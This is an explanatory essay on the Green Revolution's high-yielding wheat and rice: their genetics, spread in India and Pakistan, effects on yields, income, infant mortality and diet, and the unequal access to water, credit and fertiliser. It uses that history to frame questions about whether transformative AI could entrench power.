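# Whether a technically successful technology can still entrench power: the Green Revolution and transformative AI

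## What were the Green Revolution varieties, and what does it mean to entrench power?

The Green Revolution was a rapid rise in cereal harvests that began in the 1960s in the parts of Asia and Latin America where farmers adopted new varieties of wheat and rice. Plant breeders had developed these high-yielding varieties (HYVs) to produce much more grain per hectare when the crop has enough water and fertiliser. The seeds were a technical success, meaning that they did at scale what the breeders designed them to do, but researchers have argued since the first big harvests about who received the gain.

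A similar argument has started over artificial intelligence. Transformative AI is AI of any kind that changes society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Like the seeds, it could bring a very large gain in total output, and the dispute is about how that gain would be distributed. The Green Revolution is a useful comparison because most of it has already happened, leaving some sixty years of harvest figures, wage data, land records and election results.

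### Short plants and heavy grain

Asia's older rice and wheat varieties grew tall. Most traditional varieties of *indica* rice, which makes up about 80 percent of world rice production, stood more than 160 centimetres high at maturity (Wu, Tseng and colleagues, 2026, *Both semi-dwarf and photoperiod-insensitive traits in rice were important...*). When farmers applied a lot of nitrogen fertiliser, the plants grew heavier heads of grain on long, weak stems and fell over. Agronomists call this lodging, and it limited how much fertiliser was worth buying.

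Semi-dwarf varieties raised that limit. According to *Two Blades of Grass* (Gollin, Hansen and Wingender, 2021), the shorter plant's stiff straw holds up a heavy head, and the plant turns more of its energy into grain because it builds less stalk and leaf. In his Nobel Peace Prize lecture, *The Green Revolution, Peace, and Humanity*, Norman Borlaug (1970) said that a kilo of nitrogen had produced about ten extra kilos of grain from the old tall varieties and produced 20 to 25 or more from the new ones. Borlaug had led the wheat breeding in Mexico, so he was not a neutral source, but the mechanism is well understood.

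Semi-dwarf rice is short because of one damaged gene, *SD1*, which carries the instructions for an enzyme that the plant needs to make gibberellin, a hormone that lengthens stems. A Taiwanese variety named Dee-Geo-Woo-Gen lacks a stretch of 383 letters of DNA in that gene, so it makes less of the hormone and stays short. Because the gene works mainly in the stem, the loss does little harm to the rest of the plant. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders put the same deletion into a Japanese rice and its stems shrank from about 85 centimetres to 58. Semi-dwarf wheat instead stays short because gibberellin can no longer trigger the breakdown of a protein that restrains stem growth, as *Developmental Pathways Are Blueprints for Designing Successful Crops* explains.

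The other useful trait was insensitivity to day length. Many traditional rices flower only when the days reach a certain length, so the harvest date depends on the season, however early the farmer sows. A variety without this requirement ripens a roughly fixed time after sowing, so farmers can fit a second crop into the same year, and breeders can move the variety to another latitude without disrupting its flowering. Using about 3,000 rice genomes, Wu and colleagues argue that most modern *indica* varieties inherited both short stems and day-length insensitivity from Dee-Geo-Woo-Gen, and that the second trait has received too little credit. Borlaug illustrated its value with a farmer who used to harvest two and a half tons of grain a year from a hectare, growing wheat in winter and rice in summer, and could now harvest twelve if he fertilised heavily and sowed on time. Sowing late reduced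 the harvest to seven tons.

### From Mexico and the Philippines to South Asia

The wheat came from a programme that the Mexican Ministry of Agriculture and the Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, began in 1943, when Mexico was importing more than half its wheat. To save time, the breeders grew two generations a year, one near sea level in the northern state of Sonora and the other at 2,500 metres near Toluca, ten degrees of latitude further south. Only plants that tolerated both lengthening and shortening days did well in both places, so the Mexican wheats became insensitive to day length. As farmers used more fertiliser, yields rose to about four and a half tons per hectare, but lodging prevented further gains. From 1954 the breeders crossed their wheats with Norin 10, a very short Japanese variety, and in 1961 they began distributing the resulting semi-dwarf varieties in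 Mexico. Borlaug put the new maximum yield at nine tons per hectare under ideal conditions.

Rice followed a few years later. The Ford and Rockefeller Foundations and the Philippine government set up the International Rice Research Institute (IRRI) at Los Baños in 1960. In 1962 its breeders crossed Dee-Geo-Woo-Gen with Peta, a tall Indonesian rice, and kept only the short offspring that matured early. The result was IR8, which the press called miracle rice. According to Gollin and colleagues, IRRI first released high-yielding lines to national research programmes in 1965. Wu and colleagues date IR8 itself to late 1966. The breeders worked in public institutions with Cold War-era funding and gave their varieties away.

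India and Pakistan began testing the Mexican wheats in 1963. In 1965 Pakistan imported 350 tons of seed and India 250 for farm trials. The trials went well enough that India bought 18,000 tons in 1966 and Pakistan 42,000 tons in 1967. By the 1969–70 season, according to Borlaug's figures, Mexican varieties or their descendants covered 55 percent of Pakistan's wheat land and 35 percent of India's. The rice variety IR8 did very well in West Pakistan but suited the monsoon areas of India and East Pakistan (now Bangladesh) much less.

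In the campaign they brought from Mexico, Borlaug and his colleagues promoted new seed and also asked governments to guarantee farmers a fair price, make fertiliser and pesticides available, and lend farmers the money to buy them. Economists use the term "complementary input" for something a technology needs in order to produce its benefits. The main ones for the new wheat and rice were water, fertiliser and credit, and some people in South Asian villages had far more of all three than others.

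### The villages that received the seed

Four groups matter here, though one household could belong to more than one. Large owners farmed with hired labour or leased land out. Small owners worked their own plots. Tenants farmed other people's land for a cash rent or, as sharecroppers, for a share of the crop. Landless labourers lived on wages. Leasing did little to make access to land more equal, because how much a household could rent depended on how much it already owned. In India, the landless could often rent none at all, as Raj (1970) pointed out in *Ownership and Distribution of Land*. J. P. Singh, in the *Indian Journal of Agricultural Economics*, puts the area held by India's largest class of owners at 36.3 million hectares in 1961–62, just before the new seeds came.

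The colonial land tax lay behind this pattern. *History, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (Banerjee and Iyer, 2005) describes three ways the British collected it. Under the zamindari system, which covered Bengal, Bihar and other areas, mainly in the east, a single landlord owed the tax for a village or group of villages. He set what the peasants paid him, could evict those who did not pay, and kept whatever was left after paying the government. He could also sell or bequeath this right. Under the raiyatwari system, in most of the south and west, each cultivator dealt directly with the state and held a written record of his rights. Under the mahalwari system, in Punjab and much of what is now Uttar Pradesh, a village body owed the tax jointly. That body could be anything from one dominant family to a large number of cultivators with fixed shares.

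Several Indian states legally abolished the position of the landlords, or zamindars, in the early 1950s. Ghatak and Roy count this as one of four kinds of land reform after independence, alongside better terms for tenants, limits on how much land one owner could hold, and the consolidation of scattered plots. The zamindars had therefore lost their legal powers over the peasantry more than a decade before the first Mexican wheat was sown, though it is disputed whether the effects of those powers also ended.

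Banerjee and Iyer compared 166 districts and found that those without a landlord past had wheat yields 23 percent higher and used more irrigation, fertiliser and HYVs. The gap widened fastest between 1965 and 1980. They suggest that old hatred between landlords and peasants made it hard for people in the former landlord districts to press the state together for roads, schools and irrigation. Iversen, Palmer-Jones and Sen (2012), in *On The Colonial Origins of Agricultural Development in India*, went back to the historical records and objected to the coding of one large region, the Central Provinces. Banerjee and Iyer had classed it as a landlord area, but its landlords had much weaker rights than those in Bengal. When Iversen and colleagues recoded the region or left it out, the link between landlord history and farm performance largely disappeared.

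A finding that depends so heavily on one region is weak evidence, at least for agriculture (the recheck did not cover the results on health and schooling). It would also be easy to misuse. Even if Banerjee and Iyer are right, they found that old power got in the way of a new technology, whereas the worry about the Green Revolution is that the new technology strengthened power.

### Four questions

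People who disagree about the Green Revolution are often answering different questions. Evenson and Gollin (2001), in *The Green Revolution at the End of the Twentieth Century*, noticed that defenders talked mostly about production and hunger, while critics pointed to poor farmers who adopted the new seeds late and to regions the seeds had not reached. Both sides could be right, so it helps to separate four questions.

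**Did output rise?** This is the question of technical success. For wheat and rice the answer is plainly yes.

**Did the poor gain in absolute terms?** An absolute gain means being better off than before, regardless of how others fared. More grain in the country does not guarantee it. In *Growth and Entitlements*, Osmani (1993) uses the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between the food that is available and the food that people are entitled to through their land, wages or money. Early critics feared that small owners would lose their land to richer neighbours, that landlords would evict tenants to farm the land themselves, and that machines would replace labourers, any of which could happen even in a year of record harvests. Osmani concludes that, by and large, the worst fears did not come true.

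Inequality compares people with one another, so it can rise even when everyone gains. The Indian economist V. K. R. V. Rao worried early on that concentrating inputs on better-off farmers would widen the gaps between people and between regions. *Asian Drama Revisited* recounts that by 1968 and 1969, the anger of small farmers, sharecroppers and labourers had surprised most of the government.

**Did anyone's power become harder to contest?** Power concentration means that fewer people or organisations can decide matters that affect everyone else. Entrenchment means that power becomes harder to remove or contest, not just that its holder grows richer. Colonial land policy gives an example of each. In one district of northern India, early British officials leased a whole tract to a local raja for 80,000 rupees, "leaving the old communities entirely at his mercy", in the words of a later official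 quoted by Banerjee and Iyer. This concentrated power but did not entrench it, because the lease ended when the raja died. In neighbouring Oudh, the British wanted the large landlords as allies after the uprising of 1857. In 1859 they declared the landlords' rights permanent, hereditary and transferable, which entrenched the landlords' power over peasants because it no longer ended with a landlord's death.

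An invented village shows how the fourth answer can differ from the other three. One large owner has 20 hectares, twenty small owners have one hectare each, and twenty landless families work for the large owner. The owners all grow rain-fed wheat and harvest one ton per hectare. The large owner pays half of his 20 tons in wages, or half a ton per family.

Then the state digs a canal and the new seed arrives. The large owner can afford all the fertiliser he wants and harvests three tons per hectare, while the small owners manage two. Wages rise to 0.6 tons per family, and the village harvest rises from 40 tons to 100. Ignoring input costs, a small owner's income has doubled, a labouring family has a fifth more grain, and the large owner, after paying wages, has gone from 10 tons to 48, or from ten times a small owner's income to 24 times. So output rose, the poor gained, and inequality rose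 steeply. But the irrigation department releases the canal water by a fixed rota, whatever happens in village politics. When the large owner's brother runs again for head of the village council, the small owners campaign against him and vote him out, as they could have done before, so the fourth answer is no.

In a second version, only the source of the water changes. There is no canal, and the water comes from a tube-well, a deep bore with a pump, that belongs to the large owner. He sells the water at cost, one season at a time, to whomever he likes. Harvests and incomes are the same as in the first version. But a small owner who campaigns against the brother may get no water next winter. He could go back to the old rain-fed wheat, but he would lose a ton of grain a year, half of what he now lives on. Before the new seed came, the family could not punish him this way, because his wheat grew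 on rain, which they did not control. The fourth answer is now yes, and a survey of yields, wages and incomes would not show the difference.

The same questions can be used to sort predictions about AI. *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) discusses the possibility that transformative AI sends output soaring while wages collapse. The answer to the first question would then be yes, but the answer to the second would be no for people who live on their wages. On the third question, Wiaterek and Snoeij expect the gains to go to a narrow part of the world's population, because few countries are ready to adopt the most advanced systems. They are most concerned with the fourth question. They think that efforts to share AI's benefits are likely, on the present course, to reinforce the dominance of the United States and China, which have the most to share. A poorer country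 could then be better off for having the technology but still depend on its supplier, like the small owner who buys his water from the tube-well.

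## How much did the new varieties raise yields, incomes and survival?

According to *The Green Revolution and Infant Mortality in India* (Bharadwaj, Fenske and colleagues, 2020), India's wheat yield rose from 0.86 to 2.79 tons per hectare between 1960 and 2000, and its infant mortality fell from about 164 deaths per thousand births to 67. Irrigation, schools and medicine also spread in those decades, so to measure what the seeds contributed, researchers have to estimate what would have happened without them.

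### Comparing crops, then countries

Gollin and colleagues used the fact that breeders did not improve every crop at once. The international research centres released their first HYVs of wheat in 1965, rice and maize in 1966, cowpeas in 1974, barley in 1979, sorghum in 1983 and cassava in 1984. Wheat, rice and maize came first largely because breeders in rich countries had already worked on them for decades, so the order had little to do with how fast any particular developing country was about to grow.

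Gollin and colleagues first used a difference-in-differences method, which here compares the change in yields over time in crops more exposed to a technology with the change in crops less exposed to it. They collected data on yields in 90 developing countries from 1945 to 2010, covering 16 crops that received high-yielding varieties (HYVs) and nine minor crops, such as quinoa and buckwheat, that never did. They compared crops within the same country and year, so a drought or new road that affected all of a country's crops equally does not affect the comparison.

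Before a crop's high-yielding varieties (HYVs) were released, its yield followed the same trend as other crops' yields. Ten years after the release, its yield had risen 9 percent relative to the others, and after forty years it had risen 75 percent. The gain built up slowly because farmers adopted the new varieties gradually and breeders kept releasing better ones. Cereals gained about 1.3 percent a year, roots and tubers 0.9 percent, and pulses (beans and lentils) 0.7 percent.

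The second step turned these crop results into a prediction for each country, using what its farmers grew in 1961–64:

predicted yield multiple = sum over all crops of (crop's share of output before the HYVs × yield multiple from that crop's HYVs)

Economists call this a shift-share design. The "shift" is the gain from each crop's HYVs, and the "share" is the crop's weight in a country's earlier output. In a hypothetical example, two countries grow only wheat and cassava. At the average rate for cereals, 45 years of HYVs multiply wheat yields by about 1.80. At the average rate for roots, 26 years multiply cassava yields by about 1.26. Country A starts with 80 percent wheat and 20 percent cassava, so HYVs should multiply its overall yields by 0.8 × 1.80 + 0.2 × 1.26 = 1.69, a gain of 69 percent. Country B has the opposite mix, so its yields should be multiplied by 0.2 × 1.80 + 0.8 × 1.26 =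 1.37, a gain of 37 percent.

The last step was to check whether countries like A then grew richer than countries like B, allowing for how many people worked on farms. If half the workers in each country started out in farming, the main estimate implies that the seeds raised A's income per person by about a third relative to B's.

The predicted yield gain by 2010 was 44 percent for the average country, with land and labour held at their earlier levels. Gollin and colleagues then estimated what the developing world would have looked like in 2010 if the Green Revolution had come later or not at all.

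| Difference from the actual 2010 figure | Ten-year delay | 25-year delay | No Green Revolution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Food crop yields | −15% | −33% | −49% |
| GDP per person | −17% | −36% | −51% |
| GDP per person, least developed countries | −19% | −40% | −55% |
| Population | +4% | +10% | +18% |

The ten-year delay is the most believable scenario. The last column applies only if nobody else would ever have bred such varieties and no other source of growth would have appeared. A ten-year delay would have cost $1,273 per person on average and $392 in the least developed countries, where the loss would have been a slightly larger share of income.

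Income rose by more than the extra grain alone would explain. Workers left farming for more productive jobs, and families had fewer children, which left more working-age adults for each dependant. Fewer infants and adults died, but births fell by more than deaths, so delaying the new varieties by ten years would have added 223 million people to the 2010 population.

### Did the seeds cause the harvests?

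Some writers deny that the seeds deserve the credit, at least in India. In *The Green Revolution is a Warning, not a Blueprint* (The India Forum, 2023), the environmental scientist Glenn Davis Stone argues that harvests would have recovered from the drought of 1965 to 1967 with any seed. The government had also begun to pay more for wheat, so farmers planted more of it and less of other crops. Wheat output grew faster, but rice, maize and pulses grew more slowly, and total foodgrain output returned to its old growth rate. Stone doubts that the Green Revolution produced any extra food. The average amount of fertiliser used per ton of food rose from 8 kilograms in 1965 to 44 in 1980. The campaign site GMWatch also credits thousands of new tube-wells.

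Irrigation deserves a good deal of credit. The Wire's *How India's Green Revolution Really Happened* points out that Punjab and western Uttar Pradesh already had canals and improved seeds before the Green Revolution. Roy (2007), in *A delayed revolution*, argues that an environmental constraint had long held Indian farming back, and that the new methods succeeded partly because state aid helped peasants overcome it in some regions. But water and fertiliser worked together with the new varieties, whereas rain is a rival explanation for the gains. Before the short varieties came, the tendency of crops to lodge, or fall over, gave farmers less reason to pay for a well or urea. Stone himself accepts that the new wheats responded better to heavy fertiliser.

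His best evidence is that total foodgrain output kept growing at the same rate. However, India had been raising output partly by ploughing more land, and that expansion slowed sharply in the early 1960s. The cultivated area has stayed near 140 million hectares since the early 1970s. To keep output growing at the old rate, farmers had to get more from each hectare, through higher yields or a second crop in the year, and the HYVs helped with both. Without them, growth would probably have slowed.

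Across 90 countries, the yields of one crop after another rose faster than those of other crops only once that crop had its own HYVs, a pattern that Indian prices and rainfall also cannot explain. Comparing crops could still mislead if farmers moved their best inputs to wheat and neglected the rest. The country results help address this concern, because Gollin and colleagues found that yields averaged over all food crops rose most in the countries whose earlier crop mix favoured HYVs.

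Moscona (2019), in *Agricultural Development and Structural Change, Within and Across Countries*, provides separate evidence on India. He used a model from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization that predicts, mostly from climate, the highest yield a place could reach with traditional and with modern varieties. Districts with a large gap between the two raised their farm productivity more than others between 1964 and 1981. They did not do so between 1957 and 1964, before the seeds arrived, so they were probably not already improving faster. Because the model's modern case also assumes high inputs, the test cannot separate the effect of the seeds from that of fertiliser.

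It is therefore safe to say that the technology succeeded in raising yields, provided that "the technology" means the seed together with its water and fertiliser. The critics are right that the seed alone would have raised yields much less.

### A disagreement about national income

The income gain is less certain. Moscona found no evidence that farm productivity growth from the Green Revolution raised national income on average, and his central estimate of the effect is slightly negative.

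His explanation depends on how much a place trades. In a country that trades little food, people eat what its farmers grow. When yields rise, fewer farmers can feed everyone, and the rest can work in factories. In a place that trades freely, higher yields make farming the better business, so workers stay in it or move into it. If workers and firms learn the most in factories, the place may end up poorer than it would have been without the higher yields.

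This is also why results within a country can differ from results between countries. An Indian district behaves like a very open economy because it can sell grain to the rest of India and buy its cloth there, and people can also move between districts. If a mill closes in one district and opens in the next, the first district loses industry but India does not, so adding up the effects on districts does not give the effect on the nation.

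Moscona found that the Indian districts that gained most in farm productivity between 1961 and 1981 had higher farm wages and more villages with roads and middle schools. They also had more people in farming, fewer in manufacturing, and smaller urban populations. The pattern was similar across countries from 1960 to 1990, where higher farm productivity was associated with more land and labour in agriculture and less urbanisation. National income rose in the quarter of countries least open to trade and fell in countries more open than the median.

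Gollin and colleagues found the opposite on labour: in their data, workers left farming. Moscona's main criticism applies to the 2018 version of their work, which relied on how quickly farmers adopted the seeds. Richer or better-run countries might have adopted them faster and grown faster anyway. The 2021 version removes that problem by using release dates instead. It still depends on each country's earlier crop mix, but before 1965 incomes in the wheat, rice and maize countries were not growing significantly faster than elsewhere. The period also matters, because the income gain in the 2021 data starts about ten years after the first releases, and Moscona's data stop in 1990.

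The new varieties more likely than not raised national income, but the 17 percent figure is too uncertain to rely on. Given the standard error that Gollin and colleagues report, country A's one-third advantage over country B could be anywhere from roughly 11 percent to 60 percent. Their totals also omit effects through world prices and trade, to which Moscona attributes the harm.

### Infant deaths and later disease

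Bharadwaj and colleagues matched Indian mothers' birth histories, from surveys in 1992–93 and 1998–99, to the share of farmland under HYVs in each child's district and year of birth. In their sample, 9.8 percent of children died before their first birthday. Where the HYV share was 21 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher, the death rate was half a percentage point lower, or about a twentieth of the average rate. The result was nearly the same when they compared children of the same mother.

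The gains were larger for rural children, children of low-caste mothers, and children whose mothers had little schooling or had married young. Critics had expected the Green Revolution to bypass these groups. Girls gained about half as much as boys. Newborn boys are frailer than girls, so the same improvement may save more of them, but parents may also have spent more of the new income on sons.

Bharadwaj and colleagues acknowledge that they have no clean natural experiment. A state government that pushed the new seeds in a district might have built clinics there too. Still, infant deaths in the districts that adopted the seeds most heavily began to fall faster only around 1968, when the seeds were spreading. On this estimate, even a district that went from growing no HYVs to growing only HYVs would have saved about 24 infants per thousand births, a quarter of India's total decline in infant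 mortality. But a comparison between districts misses any benefit that reached all of them, such as cheaper grain.

More children lived, but some of them may have grown up less healthy. In *The Curse of Plenty*, Sekhri and Shastry (2024) compared Indian districts with more and less groundwater, because groundwater made the new varieties easier to adopt. Where adoption was greater, men born after the new varieties arrived had more diabetes. Shastry suggests in Wellesley College's *Nutrition Shock* that families replaced more nourishing foods with the newly plentiful rice and wheat, and that children kept the habit for life.

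Aditi Singh reached a similar result with a different method in *From Blessing to Burden*. Districts whose climate suited the new wheat and rice later grew fewer kinds of crops, grew less lentil and millet, and had less protein and fewer micronutrients available. People exposed in early childhood tended to be shorter as adults and were more likely to have metabolic syndrome, a cluster of conditions such as high blood sugar and high blood pressure.

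There are other possible explanations. The survey behind *The Curse of Plenty* records diagnoses that people reported having had from a doctor, and people in richer districts may see doctors more often. But more doctor visits alone should also have raised the rates of cancer, asthma and tuberculosis, which did not rise. Munshi, Oommen and Singh note that diabetes and heart disease become more common with economic development even among people of normal weight, so higher income could be part of the cause whatever people eat. Some of the shorter adults may also be people who would have died as infants without the extra food. The link to diet is plausible but not settled. The research does suggest that a technology built to raise grain yields did little for the rest of the diet and may have displaced some other foods, but not that the children would have been better off with the old harvests.

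### Why an average cannot show who gained

The 44 percent figure is an average across countries, whose predicted gains ranged from about 14 to about 79 percent. African farmers, for example, relied more on cassava, sorghum and millet, for which HYVs came late. The figure also doesn't show how gains were distributed within each country, because GDP per person is total output divided by population and stays the same if a landlord takes a ton of grain from a labourer.

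In the previous section's invented village, average household income rose by 150 percent, while a labouring family's income rose by 20 percent. In the Indian districts that Moscona studied, farm wages rose where productivity grew most, but the share of farm workers with rights to the land they worked fell. Someone judging progress by a district average would see the higher wages but not the change in who held the land.

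## Why did the same seed pay some farmers and regions more than others?

In the 1976–77 season, Indian farmers sowed HYVs on 72 percent of the country's wheat land, 39 percent of its rice land and only about a fifth of the land under maize, sorghum and pearl millet. Prahladachar (1982), in *Income Distribution Effects of Green Revolution in India*, used these figures and field studies from across the country to find out who had adopted the seeds and why. The price of wheat and rice seed cannot have mattered much because, as Gollin and colleagues point out, the seed reproduced itself, and many farmers bought it from other farmers or shared it. Farmers differed more in what they could put on the field along with the seed.

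### One seed, two farmers

Two inputs are complements when the return to one rises with the amount of the other. If Y is the harvest, F the fertiliser and W the water, the extra harvest from one more kilo of fertiliser is ∂Y/∂F. Complementarity means that this extra harvest grows as the field gets more water:

∂²Y/∂F∂W > 0

The seed is part of the same relationship, since by Borlaug's figures a kilo of nitrogen produced at least twice as much extra grain from the new wheats as from the old. Credit works differently. It does nothing for the plant, but a farmer buys fertiliser months before he sells the crop, so the interest rate helps decide what the fertiliser really costs him. (For AI, the complements are things like electricity, data and skills.)

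Two invented farmers, Gurdev and Ramesh, each sow one hectare with the same seed. Gurdev has a well and borrows from a cooperative at 10 percent for the season. Ramesh depends on rain and borrows from a moneylender at 40 percent. A bag of fertiliser costs as much as 150 kilos of grain, or, with interest, 165 kilos for Gurdev and 210 for Ramesh. On Gurdev's watered land, the first bag adds 400 kilos to the harvest, the second 300, the third 200 and the fourth 100. On Ramesh's rain-fed land, the first bag adds 200 kilos in an average year and the second 120.

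Gurdev buys three bags of fertiliser, because a fourth would cost more than it adds. He harvests 900 extra kilos, repays 495 and keeps 405. Ramesh rightly buys none, since his first bag would cost him 210 kilos and bring in 200. The table shows the gain from fertiliser for each combination of water and credit, excluding the cost of the well.

| | Loan at 10 percent | Loan at 40 percent |
| --- | --- | --- |
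| Well | 405 kg (three bags) | 280 kg (two bags) |
| Rain only | 35 kg (one bag) | 0 kg (no bags) |

Cheap credit is worth 125 kilos to a farmer with a well and only 35 to a farmer without one. A farmer who already has either a well or cheap credit therefore gains more from getting the other.

Averages also leave out the risk. Suppose Ramesh's first bag adds 300 kilos in two years out of three and nothing in a dry year. Even with a loan at 10 percent, he would owe 165 kilos after a dry year and have no extra grain to repay it, so a cautious man might refuse the loan. Prahladachar describes a similar vicious circle, in which harvests on small farms are unstable because the farms lack irrigation, fertiliser and pest control, and people hesitate to invest in those things because the harvests are unstable.

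A government that had only two bags to give away, and wanted as much grain as possible, would give both to Gurdev.

### Where India sent the package

India's government made roughly that choice. In 1960 it began the Intensive Agricultural District Programme, which concentrated fertiliser, credit and farm advice in a small number of districts, picked largely for their reliable water. When the Mexican wheats arrived a few years later, officials again gave priority to irrigated land. Fertiliser was scarce and the country was in a severe drought, so there was a strong case for using the inputs where they would produce the most grain.

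Punjab, Haryana and western Uttar Pradesh therefore moved first. India's wheat output rose by 63 percent between 1965 and 1970, and 76 percent of the increase came from two states, Punjab and Uttar Pradesh. In the wheat region, foodgrain output per person rose from 216 kilos a year in 1960–63 to 329 in 1970–73. Elsewhere it stayed at around 170 kilos through the 1960s. Bhalla and Alagh, two economists whom Prahladachar cites, examined 282 districts. Between 1962–65 and 1970–73, crop output grew by more than 4.5 percent a year in only 17 percent of them. It fell in 70 districts, which held more than a quarter of the land.

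The timing suggests that the new methods had a lot to do with the gap between states. Differences in foodgrain output per person hardly changed in the 1950s and widened sharply only in the 1960s, entirely because of the wheat areas. It is much harder to say which complement mattered most, because the states whose output grew fastest tended to have more irrigation, fertiliser, credit and HYVs all at once.

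Comparing smaller areas helps a little. Haryana was one of the leading states, but in two of its wheat-growing blocks, Hissar and Sonepat, coverage of high-yielding wheat was poor or farmers had been going back to local improved varieties since 1971–72. Farmers there were short of dependable water, affordable fertiliser and loans. Rice did worse. A decade into the government's HYV programme, researchers from India's Planning Commission and the Australian National University found that the new rice covered more than half the rice area in only three of 27 blocks, and less than a quarter in 21. This was partly because of the seed itself, as many places had no variety with the right growing period for the local season.

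### Wells, loans and cheap fertiliser

A tube-well lets a farmer water the crop when it needs water, instead of on the irrigation department's canal schedule, but someone has to pay for the bore and the pump. In Punjab, virtually all farmers, large and small, had taken up the new seeds by 1969–70. The same was not true in Haryana, Rajasthan and Bihar, and researchers who compared the states thought one likely reason was that reliable water there often depended on tube-wells, which mostly the larger farms owned. In North Arcot, a district in Tamil Nadu, owning a pump was the only factor associated with higher adoption of the new rice among both large and small farmers. Far fewer small farmers could afford one, although in many places small farmers later caught up in adopting the seed.

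Irrigation was not always enough to get farmers to plant the new varieties. In the East and West Godavari districts of Andhra Pradesh, nearly all the land was irrigated, whatever the size of the farm, yet many farmers of every size did not plant them. The researchers suspected that the crop cost too much to grow, or that farmers could not take the risk.

Both are partly problems of credit. In 1969 the Indian government nationalised fourteen large commercial banks, partly to increase lending to farmers. The Planning Commission team, which studied 1970 to 1975, found that small farmers still had trouble borrowing from official lenders in all its selected districts except Ludhiana in Punjab and Muzaffarnagar in Uttar Pradesh. In three districts farmers often turned to private moneylenders and big landlords, who charged 18 to 40 percent interest. Even in Amritsar, in Punjab's wheat country, a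 number of cooperative societies had stopped working because so many loans were overdue.

Some of those lenders were big landlords, and lending gave them power over small farmers who had to borrow to buy fertiliser. The seed gave these farmers a new reason to want a loan, and the landlord could refuse it. They were in much the same position as the farmer in the invented village who bought his water from the owner of the tube-well.

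India later used a general subsidy to hold down the price of fertiliser. Such a subsidy can help poorer farmers while most of the money goes to others, as Gurdev and Ramesh illustrate. If the government pays a fifth of the price, a bag costs 120 kilos of grain, or 168 with the moneylender's interest. Ramesh now buys one bag and gains 32 kilos. Gurdev still buys three and collects three-quarters of the subsidy. A loan at 10 percent would have helped Ramesh about as much, without paying Gurdev for fertiliser he was already buying.

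### Was the need for water and fertiliser a choice?

Prahladachar argues that the seeds could work as well on a small plot as on a large one, and that where the gains went mainly to large farmers, the cause was unequal access to inputs and markets.

The historian Marci Baranski puts some of the responsibility on the breeders. According to *Left Behind by the Green Revolution*, a review of her book *The Globalization of Wheat* in Issues in Science and Technology, Borlaug persuaded the Rockefeller Foundation to aim for "wide adaptation", meaning varieties that yield well in many environments. His wheats could move from Mexico to India because day length did not affect them, but they needed plenty of fertiliser and steady irrigation. Indian farmers took up two of them, Kalyan Sona and Sonalika, in the mostly irrigated north but not in the south and centre. Baranski argues that semi-dwarf wheats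 did well in trials but worse under average farm conditions, and that prominent scientists still expected plants bred for good conditions to cope with bad ones. That belief made it easier to neglect dry land, where most small farmers were.

She is right that somebody chose the growing conditions the breeders bred for, but it is less clear what a different choice would have achieved. The Rockefeller Foundation sponsored an institute in Hyderabad for the crops of the semi-arid tropics, and India set up a national project on dryland farming. But Gollin and colleagues found that when HYVs of sorghum, one of the main dryland crops, came, they raised yields only modestly. An earlier programme for dry land might have narrowed the gap between regions, but it might also have produced much less grain in the years when India was most afraid of famine.

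### Why most of Africa gained little at first

At the start of the 1960s, cereal yields in sub-Saharan Africa were less than half a ton per hectare below those in Asia and South America. The gap grew to 1.5 tons by the early 1990s and almost three tons by 2017, according to *Subsidies and the African Green Revolution* (Carter, Laajaj and Yang, 2021). For most of that time, African yields stayed around one ton, and farmers raised output mainly by cultivating more land. The statistics for many African countries are rough, but the divergence is too large to be measurement error.

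One reason is that African farmers relied on cassava, sorghum and millet, and high-yielding varieties of these crops arrived late. Breeders had little improved material to start with, and each new variety took ten years or more to cross, select and test.

A variety that succeeds in one region may be useless in another. Evenson and Gollin cite the economist Zvi Griliches's classic study of hybrid maize in the United States. About twenty years passed between the invention of the breeding method and the first hybrids on Iowa farms, and another twenty before hybrids reached Alabama. Iowa's hybrids did not suit Alabama's fields, so farmers there had to wait until breeders set up a programme in the state. Farmers in sub-Saharan Africa were only beginning to get suitable hybrids around 2001, a delay that Evenson and Gollin put at 75 years.

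Farmers without the new seed can become poorer in absolute terms when others adopt it. The adopters' costs fall, so they can sell for less, and the price of maize drops for everyone in the same market. Farmers the technology has not reached then earn less from the same harvest than they did before.

The missing seeds also help explain why African farmers used so little fertiliser, since the traditional varieties responded weakly to it. Water was scarce as well. In Mozambique's 2009–10 farm census, only about 5 percent of farming households used irrigation and fewer than 4 percent used fertiliser. Poor roads also make farming less profitable, because they raise the price of supplies and reduce what a farmer gets for his crop. If transport adds a third to the cost of Gurdev's fertiliser and takes a quarter off what he gets for his grain, a bag costs him 267 kilos of grain instead of 150, before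 interest. He would cut back from three bags to two, and Ramesh would turn down even an interest-free loan.

*Inappropriate Technology* (Moscona and Sastry, 2025) estimates how much a country's farm productivity depends on whether new crop technology suits its pests and diseases. The paper combines records of new plant varieties and patents with data on crop output and on where crop pests and diseases occur. Innovation concentrates on the problems of the countries that lead in technology. Maize that resists an insect common in American fields, for example, may have no defence against a stem borer that lives only in Africa. The more a country's pests and diseases differ from those of the leading countries, the less of the new technology reaches it and the less it produces. Using these estimates in a model, Moscona and Sastry attribute 15 to 20 percent of the differences in farm productivity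 between countries to technology that does not suit local conditions.

That is a large effect for a single cause, but other causes explain most of the difference. Africa's soils and weather don't rule out the package in most places either. Carter and colleagues cite a simulation which implies that improved maize seed and fertiliser would be worth buying on about 75 percent of the cropped area of sub-Saharan Africa, even for farmers who strongly dislike risk. However, the simulation used average prices, so it overstates how profitable the package would be in villages with poor roads.

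### A lottery for fertiliser in Mozambique

If missing complements held farmers back, supplying them should raise yields. In 2010 Mozambique's government offered 25,000 small farmers a one-time voucher for improved seed and fertiliser. The maize package included 100 kilos of fertiliser and cost $117 in the shops, of which the voucher covered 73 percent and the farmer paid the remaining $32. In Manica province, Carter and colleagues arranged with the government to assign the vouchers by lottery, so that winners and losers would differ only by chance. They followed 514 farming households, including 247 winners, through the subsidised season and the next two.

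Only 41 percent of the lottery winners used a voucher, and 12 percent of the losers got one. Winning still raised maize yields by about 23 percent on average, which implies a gain of about 80 percent for a farmer who used the package because of the lottery. In the next two seasons, without the subsidy, winners still used more fertiliser than losers, and their yields were about 19 percent higher.

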